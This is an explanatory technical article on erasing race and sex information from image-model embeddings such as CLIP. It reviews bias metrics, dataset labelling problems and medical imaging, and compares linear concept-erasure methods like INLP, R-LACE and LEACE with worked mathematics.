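# Removing race and sex from the representations of image models, compared with concept erasure in language models

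## Image embeddings and the biases found in them

Removing race and sex from an image model's representations means editing the numbers the model uses to represent a picture, so that a classifier can no longer recover the apparent race or sex of the person in it. The same edits work on age and other sensitive attributes, meaning personal properties that should not influence the model's output. Engineers make these edits because image models learn such attributes from their training data whether or not the task requires them, and can then label, rank or draw people differently by group. Much of the mathematics comes from research on language models, where the operation is called concept erasure.

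### From a photograph to a label

An image encoder is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a vector of fixed length, the picture's embedding. Pictures with similar content tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. Much of the research on removing attributes works with CLIP, a vision-language model (a model that relates images to text) from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N pairs, 32,768 in their case, and adjusted both encoders so that the N true pairs became more similar and the N² − N mismatched combinations less so. Their yardstick was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors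 and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training an encoder to match images with captions does not separate wanted from unwanted content. If a person's sex helps to tell which caption belongs to which picture, an encoder that records sex does better in training.

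To label a new picture, a user writes one short text per candidate label, for instance "A photo of a nurse" and "A photo of a doctor", and CLIP picks the label whose text embedding lies closest to the image embedding. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly shorter notation is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\big)$$

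where x is the picture, p(y_i) is the text written for label y_i, and the two functions are the encoders. Papers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training examples for the labels. The margins can be thin. Suppose a picture scores 0.27 for "nurse" and 0.25 for "doctor", and 0.03 of the nurse score, but none of the doctor score, comes from the part of the embedding that tells women from men. Without that part the label would be "doctor".

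For image search, CLIP makes the same comparison in reverse, ranking a pool of pictures by their cosine similarity to a fixed text. In labelling, as Radford and colleagues point out, the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Many of the erasers from language research aim to defeat linear classifiers in particular, so CLIP is a natural place to try them.

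To test whether an embedding contains an attribute, researchers train a probe, a small classifier (usually logistic regression), to predict the attribute from the embedding alone. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the 512-number embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, using FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs balanced by race and labeled for race, sex and age. (Most papers call the sex label "gender", but it nearly always records a person's apparent sex.) The probe was right 71% of the time for race, 95% for sex and 60% for age, compared with 14.3%, 50% and 11.1% by chance. These results don't show whether CLIP uses that information when it decides between "nurse" and "doctor". Information that a probe can still recover after an embedding has been edited is called leakage.

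### What papers mean by bias

Sometimes bias means that a model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026), CLIP's ViT-L/14 version recognised 97.6% of men as men and 93.7% of women as women from pictures of full faces. From pictures of the eye region alone, it recognised 98.8% of men but only 54.9% of women, labelling the rest of the women as men.

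Radford and colleagues had run a harsher test on the original CLIP. They used it to classify 10,000 faces with FairFace's race and sex categories plus labels such as "gorilla", "animal", "thief" and "criminal". About 14% of Black faces received a non-human label, against under 8% for every other group, and 16.5% of men received a crime label, against 9.8% of women. The results depended heavily on which labels were available. Adding the label "child" reduced the share of three-to-nine-year-olds with a crime or non-human label from 35.0% to 4.3%, without changing the image embeddings.

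In image search, bias usually means that the results are skewed toward one group. For example, the top hundred results for "a person in a suit" might show mostly men. An error rate wouldn't detect this, because every picture does show a person in a suit.

Bias can also mean an association between a group and a word, which exists before anyone asks the model for a decision. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured it for a word c by comparing its average cosine similarity to pictures of women (F) and of men (M):

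$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

A positive value means that the word is closer to women. To find the source of the bias, Girrbach and colleagues automatically labelled the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned web images on which several openly available CLIP models were trained. For each of about 2,300 social roles and occupations, they compared d(c) with the share of women in pictures whose captions contain the word. A straight line through these points accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, so most of this bias follows from simple counts in the training data.

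Their attempt to show the same for race was inconclusive, because too few captioned pictures showed people who did not look white. The raw counts were still skewed. Compared with their share of the whole collection, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often beside crime words, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked white 22% less often. In the test by Radford and colleagues, however, CLIP gave white faces a crime label more often (24.9%) than Black faces (16.4%). OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection, which could explain some of this. Another possible reason is that the test also included labels like "white man", and CLIP was poor at recognising white faces as white (58.3%), which may have made it more likely to give them other labels. An association in the data does not necessarily produce the same error in the labels. Other audits find associations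 by race and origin in the model itself. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) summarises one that linked Muslim, Black and immigrant identities with toxic texts.

All of these measurements depend on which pictures researchers use. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared 29 CLIP models and found that the one with the fourth-lowest bias by sex over a whole image set had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. They also trained systems on top of these models to answer questions about pictures and write captions. No measure of a CLIP model's bias consistently predicted the bias of the system built on it, perhaps because further training made the different models' embeddings more alike. Edits that lower bias in CLIP's embeddings should therefore matter most where a product uses those embeddings directly, as labelling and search do, and may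 matter little after more training.

### Measuring the differences

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often a model predicts a given label. Take 100 women, of whom 30 are nurses, and 100 men, of whom 10 are. A model that makes no mistakes says "nurse" for 30% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap of 20 percentage points. With many labels, Zhao and colleagues average over the set of labels C, writing a for the group:

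$$\Delta DP=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big|P(\hat{Y}=c\mid a=1)-P(\hat{Y}=c\mid a=0)\big|$$

They apply this formula to FACET, a benchmark of about 30,000 pictures of people in 52 occupations, with labels for apparent sex, skin tone and age. Each group's prediction rates add up to one, so the absolute differences between two groups add up to at most two, and their average over 52 occupations can't exceed 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues report 11.6 for unedited CLIP. If that figure is in percentage points, like the accuracy beside it, it can't come from the printed formula. It more likely compares how accurately the model labels men and women within each occupation, which is how their text describes bias in this test. The figure is therefore probably not a demographic parity gap, though it can still be useful for comparing methods scored in the same way. Use of the term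 also varies, and Ramos and colleagues apply "demographic parity" to differences in performance, which most of the fairness literature keeps separate.

Equalized odds asks for equal treatment among people who share the same true label. In the notation of Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, it requires

$$P(h(X)=y\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(h(X)=y\mid Y=y,A=a')$$

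for every label y and every pair of groups a and a′, where h(X) is the model's prediction. The faultless nurse classifier passes, despite its parity gap of 20 points. A classifier that finds 27 of the 30 female nurses (90%) but only 6 of the 10 male nurses (60%) fails by 30 points. The two criteria conflict whenever groups really differ in how often a label applies, because closing the parity gap then means mislabelling someone. Tan and colleagues note the extreme case, a model that gives everyone the same label. It satisfies demographic parity perfectly and is useless.

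Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, where a group is usually a combination of label and attribute. The standard example uses CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for sex and for features such as hair colour. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) gives results for telling blond from dark hair, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. A linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings for average accuracy alone was right 94.7% of the time on average, but only 11.9% of the time in its worst group. CLIP's zero-shot labels, which involved no training on CelebA, had a lower average accuracy (82.3%) but a much higher worst-group accuracy (75.9%). An average can easily hide a failure in a small group, because accuracy in a group that makes up 2% of the pictures can drop from 100%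 to 12% and lower the average by less than two points.

For search results the usual measure is Skew@k, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised to check how LinkedIn ranks job candidates. For a group a it compares the group's share of the top k results with the share it ought to have, and takes the natural logarithm:

$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\frac{\text{share of } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{desired share of } a}$$

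Suppose half the pool are men and 70 of the top 100 results are men. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51, for women. Ramos and colleagues report the largest signed value, called MaxSkew, which is 0.34 here, while Zhao and colleagues take the largest absolute value, 0.51. Unedited CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 0.17 on Zhao and colleagues' version, averaged over search texts that don't mention sex. A split of 58 to 42 in an evenly divided pool would give roughly the same score.

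The desired share is also a choice. Both of those papers use the group's share of the pool, whereas *They're All Doctors* (2024) uses equal shares for all groups. If the pool is 70% men, a page that is also 70% men has no skew by the pool standard and a MaxSkew of 0.34 by the equal-shares standard. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) calls the measure strongly normative because somebody has to decide what a fair page looks like before calculating the skew.

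### Where an edit to the embedding fits among the remedies

Developers can reduce these biases by rebalancing the training data or adding altered copies of pictures to it. They can also retrain the model with a penalty for unequal treatment, or adjust its decisions without changing the model. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* adjusted the decisions for the eye-region pictures by moving the threshold between "male" and "female". This removed much of the gap, although accuracy stayed below that for full faces.

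A representation intervention uses a function, called the eraser, to edit each embedding after the encoder produces it and before anything downstream uses it. The encoder's weights stay the same, so this takes less compute than retraining. It also has a wider effect than changing a threshold, which applies to only one label, because every label and every search uses the edited embedding. However, the edit may remove other information along with the attribute.

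Any such method has to beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Tan and colleagues compared such training with about a dozen fairness methods on seven image datasets. Many of the methods didn't reliably do better, while a combination of data augmentations (altered copies of the training pictures) improved parity without reducing accuracy. An improvement over a carelessly trained baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method works. The comparison included adversarial training of representations but no linear erasers, so it doesn't settle how those would perform.

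### Other uses of the phrase "concept erasure"

In work on race and sex in image embeddings, concept erasure means altering a representation so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from it. The term has the same meaning in *LEACE* (2023), a method from language-model research. Erasure succeeds by its standard, called guardedness, if no classifier of a given family, such as linear classifiers, can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Erasure doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it has learned about women and men.

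Other researchers use "concept erasure" to mean removing knowledge from a language model. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edit a model's parameters so that it can no longer answer questions about a subject such as Harry Potter. They distinguish this from removing attributes or biases from representations. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) has the same goal and reports that the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on the erased subject become near random, while its accuracy on other tasks stays intact.

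For image generators, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) defines concept erasure as selectively preventing the generation of specific concepts, such as dogs or the style of Van Gogh. *TRACE* (2025) also requires the model to still draw everything unrelated. Success depends on the images the model generates, so a probe on an embedding would not measure it.

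The categories of methods sometimes overlap. *MPSelectTune* (2026) describes LEACE and similar erasers as its predecessors, but it changes a language model's parameters, training the model to do its main task while unlearning a concept.

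## What a label of race or sex records in an image

Researchers fit an eraser to labelled pictures, and they use the same kind of labels to train the probe that tests it. If the labels record something other than race or sex, the eraser will remove that other thing too, and the test may not reveal the mistake.

### Perceived and self-reported attributes

A self-reported label records how people describe themselves, while a perceived label records how someone else described them after looking at a picture. Most image datasets have only perceived labels, because their makers collected photographs from the web and never asked the people in them to describe themselves. Perceived labels are often adequate for research on discrimination, since people who discriminate usually act on what they see. They are less reliable as a measure of identity, and the usual choice between "male" and "female" leaves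 out people who are neither.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used patients' self-reported race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how that person identifies. By that definition, a label of perceived race covers only part of race.

Some labels are taken from captions written to describe the whole picture. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used COCO, a set of everyday scenes with five captions each. They followed a common practice and labelled a picture "male" or "female" if at least two captions contained a word such as "man" or "woman", dropping pictures whose captions contained both kinds of word. These labels match those of human annotators 85.4% of the time.

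The categories for race also differ between studies. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a race classifier that merges FairFace's categories into four, with white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces in a single group. An eraser fitted to those merged labels would not target the difference between white and Middle Eastern faces.

### Errors and disagreements in CelebA

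CelebA's makers explained its 40 true-or-false attributes only by saying that a professional labelling company had assigned them. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked the labels in several ways. They had two people independently label the same 1,000 pictures. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and counted how often the original labels differed within a pair.

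| Attribute | Disagreements between two people (of 1,000) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068) | Inconsistency (0 = none, 1 = random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Pale skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |

The last column divides the number of contradictions by the number that random labelling would produce. Only about 5% of these pictures have the label "pale skin", so random labels of the same frequency would contradict each other in about 468 pairs. The actual 144 contradictions are 31% of that. CelebA has no label for race, and "pale skin" is the closest label it has.

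For the 12 attributes on which people agreed at least 95% of the time, Wu and colleagues also compared CelebA's labels with a consensus of two annotators. They found that 4.2% of the "male" labels were wrong, against 0.18% of the "not male" labels. They estimated no error rate for "young" because agreement on it was below 95%.

CelebA's sex labels are therefore accurate on average, but their errors could still matter in small groups. The standard test of worst-group accuracy groups faces by hair colour and sex, and blond men are rare in CelebA, so a few blond women mislabelled as men could make up a noticeable share of the blond men group. People also disagree about whether the person is blond in one picture out of ten, so some of the mistakes counted in the test may be matters of opinion.

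Other face datasets have similar problems. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people rechecked the labels in three datasets. In one of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the labels for most attributes were less than 80% accurate, and only 5 of the 76 attributes had labels that were more than 90% accurate. The paper treats these figures as rough indications.

### How much of a picture reveals gender

Even a correct label can correlate with things unrelated to the person's body. Meister and colleagues define a "gender artifact" as any visual cue that correlates with the gender label and that a classifier can learn and a human can interpret. To find such cues, they hid parts of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of photographs. They then trained a new classifier on each altered version and tested it on pictures altered in the same way.

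The reported AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the classifier gives a random picture labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a random picture labelled "male". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| What the classifier could use | AUC, COCO | AUC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.934 | 0.811 |
| Person only, on a black background | 0.927 | – |
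| Background, with the person's outline blacked out | 0.796 | – |
| Background, with a black box over the person | 0.708 | 0.631 |
| List of the objects present | 0.754 | 0.633 |
| Person's silhouette | 0.748 | – |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 | – |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 0.580 | – |
| White box showing the person's size and place | 0.580 | 0.622 |
| Centre point of that box | 0.515 | – |
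| Picture shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, in colour | 0.592 | 0.639 |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.580 | 0.591 |

A classifier given only the three numbers for an image's average colour predicted the sex label better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average and people labelled male 13%. The objects most predictive of "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those most predictive of "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. A classifier given only ten randomly chosen kinds of object still had an AUC of 0.58. These patterns extend beyond COCO, since a classifier trained on COCO backgrounds, with a box covering the person, still reached an AUC of 0.607 on OpenImages.

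Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that trains a network to delete the pixels that reveal gender. Of the pixels it deleted, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% on the person, and they take this as a sign that such methods mostly remove the scene. However, the background takes up most of a COCO picture. Given the average sizes above, the method probably deleted a larger fraction of the person than of the background.

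From all this they conclude that removing gender artifacts from such datasets is largely infeasible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cues to gender occur throughout a picture, in the person, the objects, the scene and the colours.
2. When someone hides one kind of cue, a classifier can still learn the others.
3. Removing gender completely therefore means altering the objects and the scene.
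4. Tasks such as object recognition need the objects and the scene.
5. So nobody can remove gender completely without harming the task.

They recommend accepting that the cues exist and designing for them, for example by training a separate classifier for each group and reporting results by group.

The experiments support the claims about cues well, but they show only what a classifier can learn when gender is its target. A model trained for another purpose may not use the same cues. Meister and colleagues say this too, and add that a cue is not necessarily harmful.

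Because cues to race and sex can appear throughout an image, removing them from the pixels means altering the scene, but an edit to the embedding doesn't need to find each cue. The encoder has already combined the tie, the haircut and the sports field into one vector before the eraser is applied. If they all shift that vector in a direction that a classifier uses to predict sex, deleting the direction removes all their contributions to it. Zhao and colleagues removed five directions for each attribute from CLIP embeddings of FairFace pictures, without locating any cues in the pictures. This reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 71% to 27% for race and from 95% to 68% for sex. Both results are still above chance (14% for race and 50% for sex), and FairFace is an easier case than COCO because its pictures show faces with little scenery.

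Deleting the "male" direction could still harm the task. If skateboards mostly appear with men, the embedding of a skateboard probably points partly in that direction, so deleting the direction also removes some of the evidence for the skateboard. How much it removes has to be measured for each task.

The cues also affect what an eraser removes from new pictures, because a "sex" direction fitted to COCO would partly be a "sports field" direction. Zhao and colleagues found a related difference between FairFace and FACET. When they ranked the 512 numbers in CLIP's embedding by how useful each was for predicting sex, the two datasets shared only 24 of their top 50, though chance alone would give about five.

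### Medical images

In medical images, how strongly an attribute shows depends on the attribute and the type of scan. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this subgroup separability, and measured it by training classifiers to predict the group from the image:

| Images | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs (PAPILA) | Sex | 0.642 |
| Eye photographs (PAPILA) | Age | 0.812 |
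| Skin photographs (HAM10000) | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin photographs (HAM10000) | Age | 0.803 |
| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin type | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Age | 0.920, 0.930 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Race | 0.936, 0.951 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, MIMIC) | Sex | 0.980, 0.986 |

Separability matters because it determines whether a model can treat groups differently. For an image x, a diagnosis y and a group a, the laws of probability give

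$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

If the image makes the group obvious, p(a | x) is close to 1 for one group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each. If the image contains little information about the group, the model has to apply the same mixture of rules to everyone. Jones and Glocker tested this by relabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy before training. Where the AUC for predicting the group from the image was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. As separability increased, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. An eraser would therefore have little information about sex to remove from the eye photographs, but a great deal to remove from the chest X-rays.

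Radiologists, who generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, were surprised that models can. Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict self-reported race and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals other than those used in training. Obvious explanations did not account for this accuracy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with about 0.65. The models still worked on X-rays so heavily filtered that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

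The information was also spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A model that saw only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 in the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues conclude, much as Meister and colleagues do, that removing race from such images may be impossible. They tested changes to the pixels but no erasers, so the same reply applies.

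Researchers disagree about what the models detect when they predict race. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that differences in how hospitals take the images are enough to explain the predictions. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to such non-biological factors. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and attributes their limited success with race to known confounders. If the same is true of X-rays, an eraser fitted to race labels would partly remove information about how the technician took the image, even though patients reported their own race.

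Models trained only to diagnose disease contain less information about race, but how much less is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues predicted race from the internal features of such a model with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, got only 0.64 in a similar test. They used only frontal X-rays and a test set with equal numbers of each disease in each racial group, which may explain part of the difference. They also tried to remove racial cues from the pixels by blacking out everything except the lungs. On another hospital's X-rays, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race less, to 0.593, and hardly changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.738). On X-rays from the original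 hospital, neither method changed the AUC for race much.

### When a model supplies the labels

CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, used CLIP to label its faces as white or Black. They then used those labels to test a method that debiases CLIP by rotating its embeddings. One version of the method uses each group's average embedding as that group's direction, so CLIP's labels affected both the edit and its score.

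A test like this can't detect errors that the labels and the model share. Suppose the top 50 search results show 35 white and 15 Black people, but CLIP labels ten of the white people as Black. The measured split is 25 to 25, so the search looks fair. Gerych and colleagues also tested their method on FairFace, which has its own race labels, so their conclusions don't depend on CelebA alone.

The people in generated pictures are not real and cannot report their sex, so a label can record only perceived sex. For *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) generated pictures of people in 83 professions. They used BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, to judge whether each person looked male or female. Zhao and colleagues did the same. If BLIP-2 relies on the kinds of cues that Meister and colleagues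 found, it might mistake a man in a nurse's uniform for a woman, and the error would count as bias in the image generator.

This way of labelling is common. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) lists seven studies that used CLIP to determine the gender of generated people, and others that used BLIP, BLIP-2 or a classifier trained on FairFace. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), the classifiers' accuracy at recognising gender in generated faces varied more by race for women than for men.

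Labels assigned by a model can still be accurate enough to show a large bias. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares the racial mix of generated faces with that of the world population. For the most skewed generator, 81% of the faces would have to change race to match. The paper argues that ordinary classifier errors are unlikely to fully explain gaps like this, partly because its classifier almost never confused Asian and white faces.

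Comparisons between debiasing methods often depend on much smaller differences. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the generator produced a person of the wrong sex in 0.78% of pictures with their method and 0.84% with Jung and colleagues' method. Each run had 1,660 pictures, so the difference is one picture, which a single BLIP-2 error could explain.

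## Concept erasure as developed for language models

Concept erasure in language models works on embeddings of words and passages, which often contain the gender of the person a text describes.

The usual test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web. Each is labeled with the person's gender (male or female) and one of 28 occupations. The task is to predict the occupation from an embedding of the biography, usually produced by BERT, an early Google language model. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) that a linear probe on BERT's embeddings predicts gender with 99.3% accuracy, compared with about 53.5% for always guessing "male".

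Deleting words like "he" and "she" from the text doesn't remove all information about gender. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) report that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after training on biographies without such words.

### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor computes a vector of scores, one per group, as b + Wx, where x is the embedding, W a matrix of weights and b a constant vector. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average loss, which is higher when the scores are worse. In *LEACE*, embeddings satisfy linear guardedness if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses, as is true of the usual loss for logistic regression.

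The paper proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. To see why equal averages are enough, write μ_z for the average embedding of group z. Because the loss is convex and the predictor is linear,

$$E\big[L(b+Wx,\,z)\mid z\big]\ \ge\ L(b+W\mu_z,\,z)$$

If every group has the same average μ, the right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, b + Wμ. So no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

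Equal averages are also necessary. Take two groups with averages μ₀ and μ₁, where group 1 makes up a share p of the data. The best constant guess in logistic regression is a probability of p for everyone, which corresponds to weights w = 0. At that point the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla_w=-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

If the averages differ, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step from w = 0 in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. A linear probe can then do better than a constant guess.

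An eraser of the form Px + b therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when the matrix P maps every difference between group averages to zero. Two groups have only one such difference, so removing one direction is enough. With k groups, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed.

The guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so this coordinate passes the test. Yet the rule "positive means female" is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the few extreme cases would make its loss too high. The example is contrived, but it shows that guardedness doesn't strictly rule out an accurate linear classifier. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the averages, which will be slightly different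 in new data.

### Choosing which directions to remove

INLP (iterative nullspace projection), from 2020, removes directions one at a time:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute, and call its weights θ.
2. Remove the part of every embedding that lies along θ, replacing x with x − θ(θ·x)/(θ·θ).
3. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings, and repeat until the probe does no better than guessing.

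The trouble is that the weights of a good probe do not usually point along the difference between the group averages. Take embeddings with just two coordinates, an overall mean of zero and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the group averages differ only in the first coordinate. The second coordinate contains no linear information about the group, but it correlates with the first, so a probe can use it to cancel some of the noise there. The best least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which is the direction (2, −1). After INLP deletes that direction, the averages still differ along the remaining one, (1, 2). A second probe succeeds, a second round deletes that direction too, and nothing is left of the embedding. Deleting the first coordinate would have been enough.

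INLP also removes useful information from real embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues compressed BERT's embeddings to 300 dimensions before erasing gender. After one round of INLP, a probe still predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy. After 100 rounds, the probe's accuracy was down to 53.2%, but accuracy at predicting occupations had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%.

Their own method, R-LACE, chooses all the directions at once by treating erasure as a game. One player picks the probe's weights θ to make the loss small, and the other picks a projection P that removes k directions to make it large:

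$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^{\top}Px_n\big)$$

Here z_n is the attribute of example n, and ℓ is the loss of, for instance, logistic regression. The set of projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the mixtures, called the Fantope, which consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm repeats three steps:

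1. Adjust θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Adjust P slightly to raise it.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

In tests, the final matrix was close to a true projection. Removing one direction reduced the gender probe's accuracy to 52.5% and left occupation accuracy at 78.9%. This was surprising at the time because many probes in a row had succeeded, which suggested that gender occupies many directions. The theorem about group averages, published a year later, explains why removing one direction is enough.

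Ravfogel and colleagues also tested an older approach, which trains the language model to defeat a probe trained alongside it. That probe performed close to chance by the end, but a new probe trained on the finished embeddings predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. A fair test of any erasure method therefore needs a new probe trained after the erasure.

### LEACE and the smallest possible edit

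Linear guardedness determines which direction P must map to zero but does not otherwise constrain P. Of the P that satisfy it, LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings, E‖Px − x‖².

The two-coordinate example is small enough to solve by hand. The group averages differ only in the first coordinate, so P must map (1, 0) to zero, which means that its first column is zero. What remains is a map from (x₁, x₂) to (ax₂, bx₂) for some numbers a and b. Both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1, so the mean squared change is

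$$E(ax_2-x_1)^2+E(bx_2-x_2)^2=(2a^2-2a+2)+2(b-1)^2$$

This is smallest at a = 1/2 and b = 1. LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1.5. A plain orthogonal projection maps it to (0, x₂), with a change of 2. LEACE replaces x₁ with the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂, whereas the projection replaces it with zero. A linear probe gets no information about the group from x₂, so it gets none from this estimate either.

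For embeddings of any size, the formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}W\,(x-E[x])$$

In this formula W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Σ_xz is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, and the matrix between W⁺ and W projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the attribute. So LEACE centres and whitens the embedding, picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

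$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the group averages and μ is the overall average. The fraction measures the embedding along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that INLP would delete first, but the edit moves the embedding along δ. In the example it subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first coordinate, which leaves x₂/2 as before.

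LEACE requires attribute labels only for fitting, not for editing embeddings. Because its solution can be computed directly from a formula, it was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE in the paper's test on biographies.

A smaller change doesn't necessarily preserve more information. The vectors (x₂/2, x₂) and (0, x₂) both contain only x₂. More generally, if an orthogonal projection removes the same directions as LEACE, a linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other, so a classifier retrained on either version could do equally well. LEACE has the advantage when the component that receives the edited vectors isn't retrained, such as the later layers of a frozen language model.

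Later linear erasers add further requirements. SPLINCE, for example, also preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label.

### Attributes that survive linear erasure

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If one coordinate is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half, both averages are zero, but the square of the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar with GloVe, a set of fixed word embeddings. R-LACE reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a word leans male or female from 100% to almost 50%, but two nonlinear probes were still right more than 90% of the time.

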